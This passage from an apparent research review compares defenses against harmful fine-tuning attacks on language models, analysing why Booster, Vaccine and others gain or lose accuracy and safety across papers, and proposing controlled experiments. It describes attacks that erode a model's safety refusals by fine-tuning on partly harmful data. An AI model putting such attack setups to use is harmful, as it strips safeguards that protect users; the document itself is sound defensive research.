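An obvious explanation for Booster's and Antibody's gains is that they stop harmful examples from interfering with the task. However, most of the gain is still there when the data contain no harmful examples. These are the GSM8K results for Llama-2-7B:

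| Harmful ratio | Undefended (%) | Vaccine (%) | Lisa (%) | Booster (%) | Antibody (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 14.4 |

Booster gains 4.3 points on clean data and 5.2 points when 25% of the data is harmful, so blocking harmful examples can explain at most about one point of its advantage.

The undefended model may be under-trained. It learned from 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one-fiftieth of the rate used for safety training. In the original Vaccine experiments, undefended Llama-2-7B scored 23.4% on GSM8K after more passes over about five times as much data, so 12% is well below what the model can reach. With more training, it might catch up with Booster.

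Alternatively, Booster may give the model a better starting point than ordinary safety training does. This would fit Huang and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary safety training overfits to refusals. In the Vaccine experiments, Llama-2-7B scored 27.8% on GSM8K without safety training, 4.4 points higher than with it. Antibody's ablation also fits this explanation, since the gain appears before any change to the fine-tuning.

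Results on stronger models favor the better starting point, but not decisively. In the *Antibody* experiments, Booster raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.0 points on Qwen-2-7B and 2.2 on Gemma-2-9B, while Antibody raised it by 2.6 and 0.7. These models could probably solve many of the problems before any fine-tuning, so a defense can score higher by preserving more of that skill. But when Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Gemma-2-9B, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

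The two explanations can both be true, because a poor starting point matters most when training is short. In Huang and colleagues' SST-2 experiments, Booster led the undefended model by 7.2 points with 500 user examples but by only 0.1 with 1,000. On GSM8K, the lead was 1.3 points with 500 examples, zero with 1,500 and 2.0 with 2,000, so it did not clearly shrink as examples increased.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) found large losses with the same defenses on Llama-3.1-8B, using 10% harmful data and the same number of examples, passes and learning rate for fine-tuning:

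| Defense | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K harmful score | Average accuracy, four tasks (%) | Average harmful score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 82.8 | 71.1 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Vaccine | 75.1 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| Booster | 76.2 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 62.3 |
| Lisa | 72.2 | 40.4 | 73.5 | 52.5 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 82.6 | 5.6 | 78.2 | 5.7 |

In *Safety Anchor*, Booster lost 6.6 points on GSM8K, about four standard errors. The choice of baseline may explain why this contradicts the other experiments. The undefended model in *Safety Anchor* appears to be an already safety-trained model, fine-tuned directly on the user's data. In the other experiments, the undefended model first went through the provider's own safety training, which can reduce accuracy. Booster could therefore preserve accuracy better than ordinary safety training but worse than fine-tuning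 a good chat model with no defense. *TamperBench* found that Booster lowered a released chat model's general ability, which is consistent with this explanation.

The last row is the paper's own method, which doesn't change the safety training. During fine-tuning, it uses eight harmful prompts and penalizes changes to the model's final internal state just before the model chooses the first word of its response. Raising the penalty from 50 to 200 lowered the harmful score on SST-2 from 5.8 to 4.1 and accuracy from 94.2% to 92.9%. The near-zero accuracy loss at the default setting is promising, but no independent group has reproduced it.

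An experiment to separate the explanations would start with three copies of a model: one as released, one with ordinary safety training, and one with Booster. The researcher would measure each copy's accuracy before fine-tuning, then train it on clean GSM8K data at several learning rates until validation accuracy stopped improving. If the best undefended model matched Booster, the original baseline was under-trained. If Booster still beat ordinary safety training, it provided a better starting point. Comparing both with the released copy would show whether either kind of safety training improved accuracy.

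A comparison with ordinary safety training run for fewer passes would also help. If overfitting to refusals is the problem, stopping earlier might give the same accuracy gain without Booster.

### Why Vaccine protects in one paper and fails in another

Vaccine lowered the harmful score in its original experiments but raised it on three of the four tasks in *Antibody*. Three sets of experiments tested Vaccine on Llama-2-7B with SST-2 data that were 20% harmful, and all three used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 20 passes and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

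| | Original Vaccine tests | Booster tests | *Antibody* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in safety training | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,972 |
| Safety-training learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Safety-training passes | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful test prompts | 500 | 1,000 | 699 |
| Harmful score, undefended | 60.0 | 61.7 | 36.3 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 56.6 | 55.2 | 44.2 |
| Accuracy, undefended (%) | 94.2 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
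| Accuracy, Vaccine (%) | 95.0 | 93.2 | 91.7 |

Better ordinary safety training explains part of the difference. In the original tests, Vaccine's advantage on clean data was close to its average advantage, so it was apparently making up for weak refusal training. In the Booster tests, both models had a harmful score of only 1.3 on clean data, so Vaccine had no weak refusal training to make up for.

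However, Vaccine helped in the Booster tests once the data contained harmful examples. Those tests used almost the same amount of refusal data, learning rates and number of passes as the tests in *Antibody*, so these settings are unlikely to explain why Vaccine failed in *Antibody*.

The choice of harmful data is a more likely explanation. *Antibody* reports that the older datasets, including the one in the Booster tests, had overlapping examples in the safety training, the attack and the safety test. Its own experiments used a separate set for each. Vaccine hardens refusals to the prompts in its safety training, so overlap could make it look more protective than it is on new prompts. *Jailbreak to Protect* also used different harmful data for the provider and the user, and suggests that alignment-stage defenses overfit to the provider's data.

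Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because Booster's harmful score on SST-2 was lower in *Antibody* (14.3) than in Booster's own paper (25.5). The adapters may also matter. *Antibody* describes Vaccine as using a separate adapter for the user's task but does not mention this for the other methods, so its comparison may reflect a different adapter setup as well as Vaccine itself.

Vaccine may also target the wrong problem. It assumes that refusals fail because the model's internal embeddings drift. *Safety Anchor* tested this by training a model on harmful examples while penalizing drift at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while drift stayed about the same. Preventing drift may therefore help in some setups without reliably protecting refusals.

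Results within *Antibody* also vary by model. On Gemma-2-9B, Vaccine raised the harmful score by 6 to 12 points on all three tasks. On Qwen-2-7B, Vaccine lowered it by 4.1 points on SST-2 and 2.3 on AGNews but raised it by 3.6 on GSM8K.

To find the cause, researchers would need to start with the Booster setup and change one thing at a time, first the harmful test prompts, then the attack data, then the adapters. *SafeTuneBed* could help because it provides shared datasets, harmful variants of them and common safety tests for defenses at all three stages. Until someone runs that comparison, a provider considering Vaccine should test it on harmful prompts that appear in neither the safety training nor the simulated attack.
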